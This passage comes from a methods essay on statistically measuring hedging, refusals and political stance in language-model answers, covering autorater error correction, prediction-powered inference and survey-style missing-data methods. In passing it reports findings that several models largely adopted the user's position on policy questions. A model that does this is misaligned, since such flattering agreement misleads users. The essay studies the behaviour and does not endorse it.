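where *r* is the correlation between two judgments of the same item. On the 150 items from the easier set, *r* was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repetition barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/*r*. Treating the ten as independent typically made standard errors 2.7 times too small.

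Repetition can also mislead researchers who use it to estimate error rates without human labels. A common statistical method estimates these rates from how often the repeated judgments disagree. Zhang and Martinez found that a version that assumes the errors are independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, because the model's consistency made it look accurate. Allowing for correlation between errors helped considerably, but the estimates were still poor when *J* was below about 0.2.

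Human labels for a tenth of the items helped more. Where *J* was above zero, they cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3. The researchers chose those items so that the mix of right and wrong answers matched the full set, so a random sample would have reduced the error somewhat less.

### Validating the comparison

An autorater's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is accurate enough for a particular comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested this by comparing prompts instead of demographic groups, but the arithmetic is the same. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Some prompts were neutral, and others pressured the model, for example by insisting that an invented film was real. An autorater then flagged responses that made unsupported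 claims.

On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 percent for one kind of prompt to 33.3 percent for another, even though its F1 score was 0.916. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, so 0.916 would normally be accepted as good validation. With only 48 responses per prompt, some of the spread in false-positive rates could be chance, and a test of whether all six rates were equal gave a *p* value of 0.105.

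The stronger evidence comes from a separate set of 300 model-question pairs, each of which Crayton ran with four follow-up prompts. A second language model provided the reference labels for all 1,200 responses.

| Comparison of prompts | Difference by automatic scorer | Difference by reference labels | 95% interval for reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses certainty, against neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 points | −3.2 to +7.8 |
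| User insists the thing exists, against neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 points | +2.1 to +11.8 |
| User insists the thing exists, against telling the model to assume it does | −16.3 points | −16.7 points | −22.3 to −11.1 |

The same scorer was almost exactly right about one difference and overstated another by 7 points. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this, so researchers need to check each comparison they plan to report. No human checked Crayton's reference labels, so they may contain errors too. A second language model's labels for the same responses also gave a first difference of 2.3 points, but both models could have made the same mistake.

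*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that scores from language models can produce a significant difference between groups that human scores do not. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics and found no significant difference in quality between the topics (*p* = 0.47). Arawjo then had six language models score the essays and averaged the results. The averages agreed with the human scores at a kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement", but they differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic. After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of human-scored essays, and the corrected test found a significant difference in 5 percent of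 them, about the rate expected by chance.

Arawjo also uses simulated data to show how an autorater can hide a difference. A feature improved an app's feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale and also made it shorter. The autorater gave longer text higher scores, so its scores showed no improvement. They agreed closely with human scores (0.83, where 1 is perfect), but only the corrected comparison showed the benefit. Hedged responses are often longer than plain ones, so an autorater whose scores depend on length could easily distort a comparison of hedging too.

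### Prediction-powered inference

Arawjo's correction is a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many autorater labels with a small number of human ones. It doesn't require estimates of sensitivity or specificity. The researcher measures how far the autorater's rate is from the human rate in a random sample with both kinds of labels, and subtracts the difference from the autorater's rate for everything else:

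estimate = autorater's rate for all other responses − (autorater's rate − human rate, in the sample)

Suppose humans label 1,000 random responses about Eastbrook. They should find about 20 hedges, while the autorater flags about 57. The autorater's rate is therefore about 3.7 points too high, and subtracting that from 5.7 percent gives 2 percent. For Northport, the autorater flags about 28 and humans find 20, so the estimate is 2.8 − 0.8, also 2 percent. As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, each group needs its own labeled sample, because subtracting the average of the two differences from both rates would leave the false gap unchanged.

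Responses without human labels are like missing answers in a survey, but here the researcher has the advantage of choosing which labels are missing. If the researcher labels a random sample of the responses, the remaining labels are missing completely at random.

A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the autorater's labels get. If those labels are nearly useless, the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies them to the gap between Northport and Eastbrook, assuming that each town has 10,000 responses labeled by the autorater, including a random sample of 500 also labeled by humans.

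| Method | Expected gap | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Autorater labels only | 2.9 points (false) | ±0.6 points |
| Human labels only | 0 | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 0 | ±1.3 points |

The uncorrected labels give the most precise estimate, but it is wrong. The Rogan-Gladen correction and the simpler form of prediction-powered inference are both less precise than using the 500 human labels alone. PPI++ is modestly more precise than the other unbiased methods. Hedging is so rare here that even a few percent of false positives make the autorater's labels much less informative.

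Chen and colleagues found a similar ranking in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human choices for 10 percent of the comparisons and autorater labels for the rest. The 90 percent intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with the Rogan-Gladen correction. For some pairs of models, uncorrected labels were worse than either method because the intervals they produced never contained the true value.

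*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the true rate in the human-labeled sample differs from the rate in the data under study, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased under these conditions. With Rogan-Gladen, a team could therefore label one set of responses and reuse it for new models that hedge more or less often. But reusing one group's labels for another assumes that the autorater is equally accurate for both, which is false under differential misclassification. For comparisons between groups, PPI++ with a fresh random sample from each group is usually better.

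### How to draw and size a human-labeled sample for each group

Researchers should choose which groups to compare before they look at the results, because every group needs its own validation sample. Separate samples for 205 identities are hardly feasible, and 23 responses per identity leave little to sample from. A study like the one by Javed and colleagues could instead validate a few broad comparisons, such as stateless peoples against everyone else.

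The responses that people label should be a random sample from each group, ideally with the same questions in every group. Researchers must not use those responses to write or adjust the autorater's instructions. Arawjo notes that even looking at disagreements and tweaking the prompt makes the autorater seem more accurate than it is. The people who label the responses shouldn't see the autorater's labels or, unless they need it, the group's name. At least two people should label some of the same responses, since no correction can be more accurate than the human labels it relies on.

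Published advice on sample size mostly concerns common outcomes. Arawjo recommends at least 15 human labels per group and preferably 30. That may be enough for essay scores, but a sample of 30 responses about Northport would contain a hedge less than half the time. The human and the autorater would also have about a 70 percent chance of agreeing on all 30, which would make the correction zero and the autorater look perfect. To prevent this, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per group, one in each direction. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide when the observed rate is 30 percent, but an interval of that width is of little use when the true rate is 2 percent.

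The right number of human labels depends on how large a difference in false positives would matter. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, at rates of around 20 to 30 percent, takes about 292 responses without the behavior in each group. By the same kind of calculation, detecting the difference between 1 percent and 4 percent in the Northport example takes about 420 such responses per group. Halving a margin of error takes about four times as many labels. With 2,000 human labels per town, for example, the margin of error from human labels alone would fall from ±1.7 points to about ±0.9.

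Another approach needs fewer labels. It labels a larger share of the responses that the autorater flagged than of the rest, because most of the real hedges are among the flagged ones. Dobi and colleagues do something similar at Pinterest, where content that a separate program rates as risky is more likely to enter the sample. Weights like those used for survey nonresponse then keep the estimate unbiased.

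For Eastbrook, researchers might label 200 flagged responses and 300 unflagged ones. About 31 percent of the flagged responses should turn out to be real hedges. Since flagged responses are 5.7 percent of the total, these hedges add 1.8 points to the hedging rate. The autorater also misses hedges in about 0.2 percent of the unflagged responses, which adds another 0.2 points. With the same design in both towns, the margin for the gap is about ±0.8 points, compared with ±1.3 for PPI++ with the same number of labels. The ±0.8 figure is somewhat optimistic, because a sample of 300 unflagged responses will often contain no hedges, and the usual formulas are unreliable with counts that low.

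The weights are essential. In Crayton's study, 97 percent of the scorer's flags for one kind of prompt were correct in the balanced sample, but only 63 percent were correct in a sample with extra difficult cases. A researcher who treated the second sample as representative would have badly underestimated how often the scorer's flags were correct.

In the human rights study, people could read every flagged response. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one autorater flagged about 250 responses. Reading them all would remove the false positives and show whether the hedges labeled for people from Cuba or Singapore are real. The researchers would still need to read a random sample of the roughly 4,500 other responses to find hedges both autoraters missed. If they read 300 and found none, the rate of missed hedges could still be as high as 1 percent, or about 45 responses, which is half the number of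 hedges the study counted for that model. They would have to read about 3,000 and find none to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent.

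## Which survey corrections suit hedged model answers?

Even with perfect labels, a researcher has to decide what to do with the responses labeled as hedges. A survey researcher might drop a "don't know", fill in the missing answer or put bounds on what it could be. Whether any of these corrections makes sense for a hedge depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

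### What users read, or what the model would choose

Javed and colleagues print one hedged response, with the names removed, to the question of whether people from a certain country should have the right to return to it. The model wrote that the question involved complex considerations, then listed arguments in favor and arguments against, including national security. The autoraters labeled this both hedging and non-affirmation.

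A hedged response is an observed outcome if the estimand is what users read, but missing data if the estimand is the side the model would take if it had to choose. The second estimand makes sense only if the model would reliably choose the same side.

When a model impersonates people, the estimand becomes how a human group would have answered. A hedge from a simulated person may then be a correct imitation of a "don't know" or a failure of the simulation.

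How often users see hedges also depends on what they ask. Suppose a model hedges on 10 percent of political questions and 1 percent of all others, no matter who asks. If 20 percent of one group's questions are political and 5 percent of another's are, the first group will get hedges in 2.8 percent of responses and the second in 1.45 percent. Javed and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs in which only 1.2 percent of queries sought advice, so an average over their 23 questions is a poor guide to what users see on a typical day.

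Some studies of language models have missing data in the survey sense, where a person could have given an answer but didn't. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) estimate the average score that users would give a model when many of them leave no score. They assume that the scores are missing at random, which would be false if annoyed users closed the window without leaving one. Comparing two groups' satisfaction with hedged answers could therefore require survey corrections, even when counting the hedges doesn't.

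### Is there a stance behind the hedge?

Early studies of political bias in language models mostly assumed that the models had political opinions to measure. Many used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 of these studies and found that ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

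They then gave the test to ten models without that pressure. Four models never picked an option, and the highest rate among the others was 76 percent. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick an option, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side and 6 were refusals. Pressure worked on only some models. Under pressure, the GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 80 percent of the time, while the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose, but stopped when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

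The answers produced under pressure weren't stable either. Small changes to the opening question, such as "view" for "opinion", produced contradictory answers from Mistral 7B on 14 of the 62 statements and from GPT-3.5 on 23. When Röttger and colleagues asked for free text with a clear stance, such as a blog post, the majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 23 statements for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, and it never changed the other way. The format evidently shifted answers in one direction, so averaging over formats wouldn't cancel the shift. Röttger and colleagues argued that if a model takes a side only when forced, its choice is a poor basis for conclusions about the model.

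Those models are now several generations old, and there is better evidence for a stance in newer ones. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose a side on 220 questions with no correct answer, six times per question. The choices were far from random. They split evenly in only 13 of the 1,320 combinations of model and question, whereas coin flips would have split evenly in about 410 (31 percent).

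The forced choices also predicted what the models wrote when they were free to hedge. In new conversations, a user who leaned toward one side asked for help thinking the question through. When the user's view conflicted with the model's forced choice, 46 percent of replies criticized that view one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the two agreed. In the three models with public weights, the researchers could also tell from internal activity whether the user's view matched the forced choice. Altering this activity reversed the advice of two of the three models.

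Their results on public policy are the most relevant to hedging. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. When forced to choose on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of them and Sonnet on 4 percent. As survey respondents, Muse would look like someone withholding an opinion and Sonnet like someone with hardly any opinion to give. A hedging rate can't distinguish the two. Muse seems the most like a person hiding a stance, but it was also the model whose replies barely changed when the researchers altered its internal activity, so the evidence that a stance shapes the text is weakest for Muse.

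Pradhan and colleagues define a model's position as its forced choice in their test, not as a belief. They used only one prompt template for each kind of request. Consistent answers to one wording are weak evidence of an opinion, as they were when surveys asked about the Monetary Control Act.

Answers agree much less when the wording or format changes. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, asked eight models about 104 items in several wordings. They compared the overall stance of the responses across three wordings that left room for an opinion. Agreement was between 0.22 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

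In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models react to politicians' social media posts by answering multiple-choice questions, replying to the post or quoting it with a comment. They examined 2,000 cases for one model, Gemma-3-12B, and kept the 1,460 in which at least four of five multiple-choice prompts gave the same result. All three formats agreed in 714 of these, or 48.9 percent.

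Many of the disagreements were between a position and a neutral answer. Annotators read 30 conflicting cases, with three responses each, and found 22 responses that agreed or disagreed only weakly or with qualifications. Low agreement between formats therefore doesn't prove that a model has no stance, but it does mean that the answer a researcher fills in for a hedge will often depend on the format it came from.

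Osman and colleagues also found that the share of neutral answers rose with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. It rose from 3 to 22 percent in Gemma, 0 to 11 percent in Llama and 5 to 16 percent in Qwen. Developers may have trained these models to withhold a position or to no longer have one, and the figures fit both explanations.

Some models seem to have a stable stance on some questions, but a researcher has to demonstrate this for each model and question. Until then, a forced choice is a separate result that shows how the model behaves when forced to choose, and it can't be treated as the answer behind a hedge.

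### Agreed and contested questions

Whether a hedge is a fault depends on the question, not on whether the hedge counts as missing data. Any response without a clear yes falls short when the answer is agreed, as it is on whether people should be free from slavery. But a balanced response may be the best one to a contested question, so a high hedging rate on such questions may be desirable.

Equal treatment still matters on contested questions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) treats hedging as an outcome and compares it between the "pro" and "con" sides of 14 topics. It reports that all 11 models hedged more on the con side, by an average of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The direction was the same in all 16 languages tested. A model could reasonably hedge on both sides of every topic, but hedging more on one side needs a justification, such as weaker evidence for that side.

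Whether a question is contested doesn't by itself explain how much a model hedges. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested argued for their own side more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy, although neither kind of question had an agreed answer.

Researchers should sort questions into agreed and contested before they collect responses, because they may be tempted to call a question contested after seeing a favorite model hedge on it. Some questions will be hard to sort. Liu and Ren included 24 questions with verifiable answers, on which an invitation to give an opinion should have little effect. They also included 15 claims that look settled but are disputed by experts, where the right response expresses some uncertainty. A study that classed those 15 as agreed would wrongly penalize models for expressing it.

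### An example with 460 responses per group

Suppose a researcher asks a model 23 questions about universal rights, 20 times each, for the people of Northport and again for the people of Eastbrook. Each town gets 460 responses. For Northport, 400 are a clear yes, 50 are hedged and 10 are a no. For Eastbrook, the counts are 445, 5 and 10. None of the hedged responses contains a yes.

The table shows the share of yes answers under five ways of handling the hedges.

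| | Northport | Eastbrook | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses counted | 87.0% | 96.7% | 9.8 points |
| Hedges dropped | 97.6% | 97.8% | 0.2 points |
| Hedges counted as half a yes | 92.4% | 97.3% | 4.9 points |
| Hedges replaced by the most common answer | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0 points |
| Bounds | 87.0–97.8% | 96.7–97.8% | −1.1 to 10.9 points |

The model hedges about one time in nine when users ask about Northport and about one time in 92 when they ask about Eastbrook. Dropping the hedges erases this difference. The 0.2-point gap is correct, but it only compares how often the model says yes when it takes a side.

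Counting a hedge as half a yes halves the gap, but the only reason for using 0.5 is that it lies between 0 and 1. The bounds are accurate for the side the model would choose if forced, provided that it would choose one, and they show that the data are not enough to tell which town would do better. But they make the comparison look uncertain, even though the difference in what users read is clear from the counts.

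If some hedged responses had contained a yes, like response B in the first section, the researcher would have needed a fourth category for them.

### When one model gives every answer

Weighting and imputation use people who answered to represent similar people who didn't. When one model gives every answer, there are no similar people, so the researcher has to assume that an answer the model gave elsewhere shows what it would have written instead of a hedge. That answer could come from sampling the same prompt again, asking a different question, rewording the question or forcing a choice. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence, and the disagreement between formats is evidence against the last two.

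Repeated sampling shows how often a model hedges on a prompt, but it doesn't reveal an answer behind each hedge. Suppose 14 of a model's 20 responses to a prompt about voting are yes and the other six are hedges. Users who send this prompt have roughly a 30 percent chance of getting a hedge. The six hedges don't count as yes just because every direct answer was yes. Counting them that way would be reasonable for a person who said yes on 14 days and seemed tired on the other six.

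If all 20 responses hedge, there is no direct answer to copy. The assumption that Zeng and colleagues state formally includes the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The researcher can't tell whether that condition holds here, because the model might answer directly up to about 14 percent of the time, or never.

The margin of error also depends on which questions the claim covers. If the claim is only about these 23 questions in this wording, the repeated responses are independent draws, and the 95 percent margin for the 9.8-point gap is at most about ±3.5 points. If the claim is about questions on rights in general, the 23 questions are the sample. With a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same question, 20 responses would carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the margin would grow to about ±11 points. Asking the same questions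 about both towns would narrow this margin.

### Verdicts on the corrections

| | The group asks | The question is about the group | The model impersonates the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the human survey's codes |
| Dropping hedges | No | No | Only if the human figures also leave out "don't knows" |
| Imputation | No | No | For failed runs, with a check |
| Selection model | No | No | No, without a valid extra variable |
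| Bounds | For failed calls and unclear labels | For failed calls and unclear labels | Yes, for missing answers |
| Follow-up | As a separate outcome | As a separate outcome | If the human interviewers used one |
| Varying the format | Yes, among formats that users use | Yes | As a check on the human survey's format |

Separate codes are the only correction that suits every role without conditions. A single code can hide differences between groups, as data from *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) show. The study collected 360 responses from three small models to prompts about living or working with Americans or North Koreans who had a history of mental illness. Of the 180 responses about each group, 43 about North Koreans and 20 about Americans were refusals. Another 8 about North Koreans and 28 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered.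 Combining refusals and disclaimers would give 51 for North Koreans and 48 for Americans, which is almost no difference.

All the refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also wrote most of the disclaimers. When it answered, it added disclaimers at similar rates for both nationalities, so part of the gap in disclaimers arose because it answered fewer prompts about North Koreans. Counting disclaimers separately among all responses and among answered ones shows this effect.

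Dropping refusals is wrong both when comparing groups that ask questions and when comparing groups that questions are about, because it deletes the difference in service or endorsement. Including refusals doesn't help if the scoring step treats them as harmless. Kashif and colleagues ran their data through seven tools that score text for bias. One tool, a Mistral model used as a judge, flagged responses about North Koreans 5.0 times as often as those about Americans when refusals were left out, and 3.8 times as often when they were included. It rated nearly every refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the group that was refused more often look better treated. One list of offensive words seemed to detect the refusals, but only because it contained "can", which matched the start of "can't".

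Dropping hedged answers from simulated people is defensible when the human survey also reports results without "don't knows" and the researcher gives both non-answer rates. But a hedge can also mean that the model failed to impersonate the person. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), researchers assigned one model to agree with controversial statements, another to disagree and a third to be diplomatic. Responses to sensitive prompts sometimes drifted toward hedged positions anyway, so the researchers stopped treating the assigned stances as controlled conditions. Researchers should not read such hedges as the opinions of the people being simulated.

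*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, leaves out refusals and then repeats the analysis with each refusal imputed as the most common answer to that question. This is a sensible check if the estimand is which option the model prefers. But in the two-town example, the same step turns every hedge into a yes and gives both towns 97.8 percent.

Imputation is best suited to a simulated person whose questionnaire fails in one run and succeeds in two others, as happened to many of Llama's personas in the study of abortion stigma. All three runs use the same prompt, so they match more closely than different survey respondents can. A researcher can partly check whether the failed runs would have produced similar scores by comparing the successful runs of personas that fail often with those of personas that rarely fail.

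Selection models are less suitable for hedged model answers because they rely on unrecorded traits that affect both a person's willingness to answer and their opinion. A language model's repeated responses to one prompt differ only through random choices in text generation, and no respondent's traits carry over from one response to the next. A researcher could fit the equations to differences between prompts, but would still need a variable that changes how often the language model hedges without affecting the side it takes. An instruction to choose a side is the obvious candidate, but the results of Röttger and colleagues suggest that instructions and formats often change the side too.

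Bounds suit answers that are missing entirely. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models predict the answers of 430 real people, and lets the error for each missing prediction range from the minimum to the maximum possible. In 256 of 270 comparisons, missing predictions alone couldn't have changed which method looked better. After the researchers also allowed for uncertainty from the choice of participants, only 102 comparisons had a clear direction. Without the bounds, it would have been hard to know that missing predictions were a smaller problem in this study than the sample size.

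Bounds can account for calls that returned no text and responses that the autorater couldn't classify, whether a group is asking the questions or being asked about. If three of Northport's 460 calls had failed, counting all three as hedges rather than as yes answers would raise its hedging rate by less than one percentage point.

### Why a follow-up can change the answer

Probing a "don't know" can change people's answers, as it did for the attitude questions about welfare. A model may have no earlier opinion for the probe to uncover. It generates each reply from the whole conversation, so both its hedge and the probe become input for the new answer. Before the probe, its internal activity may carry some information about which side it would choose, but the probe changes that activity too.

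In Liu and Ren's experiment, how often responses took a position depended heavily on the user's wording. When the user asked the model to describe the range of opinions, responses contained almost no positions of the model's own. When the user said that the answer seemed fairly clear-cut and asked whether the model agreed, positions were nearly as common as when the user asked for the model's personal view. For three of the eight models, they were more common.

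The direction can also depend on the user. On public policy, three of the six models in the study by Pradhan and colleagues largely adopted the user's position. After a hedge, such a model may well answer yes to "Surely they should be allowed to vote?" and may answer no to "Surely not?" Both experiments used single prompts rather than a second question after a hedge, so they only suggest what a follow-up might do.

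A researcher could measure how a follow-up affects the answer by saving a conversation that ends in a hedge and continuing it with four different follow-ups, generating 20 responses to each. The follow-ups would repeat the question, ask neutrally for a yes or no, lean toward yes, and lean toward no. If nearly every response to all four were yes, the researcher could fairly report that the model answers yes when pressed. If 19 responses were yes when the user leaned toward yes but only 3 when the user leaned toward no, the follow-up's wording would be producing the answer.

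The result after a follow-up is useful in itself. Even if a model always says yes on the second attempt, people who ask about Northport have to try again in 11 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for Eastbrook. A study of what users read could report both the first answer and the number of attempts needed to get a direct one.

Simulated people should get a follow-up question only if the real respondents did. Otherwise the follow-up alone would give the simulation fewer "don't knows" than the survey.

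### What varying the format can show

Survey researchers give the "don't know" option to a random half of their sample because answering one version of a question affects how a person answers the other. A model can answer every version, each in a new conversation, so researchers can compare formats on the same questions. They need random selection only to choose among the many possible wordings.

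Including a forced choice among the formats has practical advantages. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), it gives a consistent basis for comparing millions of responses, and open answers at that scale would take too much computing. But multiple-choice scales can introduce errors, including a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) therefore collected open answers as well.

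The way researchers write open prompts can also affect the results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts made by inserting a topic into a fixed template with prompts that a language model wrote in the style of real users. The two sets gave systematically different estimates of the same model's political stance. The difference was clearest when the user was supposed to be neutral, because the templates exaggerated the leaning suggested by the inserted text. Human judges also found the templated prompts less realistic. If a template's wording fits some groups better than others, a difference in hedging between those groups could come from the template.

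A result is more convincing if it holds across formats, but an average over formats is hard to interpret unless users encounter those formats in the same proportions. It is usually better to report each format separately and give most weight to the one closest to actual use.

When a model simulates survey respondents, the main response format should be the one the human respondents saw. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes that removing the midpoint of a scale can change the answers of both people and models. A mismatch in the options could therefore look like a failure to imitate the group. The human answers also contain errors, and a simulation that matched them perfectly would reproduce their hidden "don't knows".

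### A short reporting protocol

1. State the estimand, including whether the group asks, is the subject or is impersonated, and whether the aim is to measure what users read, what the model chooses when forced or how a human group would answer.
2. Sort the questions into agreed and contested before collecting responses, and say what a good answer to each would contain.
3. For each group, publish the number of requests and the counts of clear yes, hedged yes, hedge without a yes, no, refusal, unclear response and failed call. Use all requests as the main denominator.
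4. Publish the exact labeling rule. In a second dataset, Kashif and colleagues found that a search for "can't" missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. The ratio of refusals between North Koreans and Americans was 1.15 with the faulty search and 1.76 with the corrected one.
5. Check the autorater against human labels within each group being compared.
6. Sample each prompt several times at the settings that users get, and give the number of prompts as well as the number of responses.
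7. Use the same questions for every group and compare them in pairs. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) does this for 100 prompts in English and Somali, with a test based on the prompts refused in only one language. It also gives a proper interval for a refusal rate of 100 percent, which with 100 prompts runs from 96 to 100.
8. Report forced choices and follow-ups in their own tables, with the share of responses that still took no side.
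9. If any answers are imputed or bounded, name the missing quantity and show the uncorrected counts next to the result.
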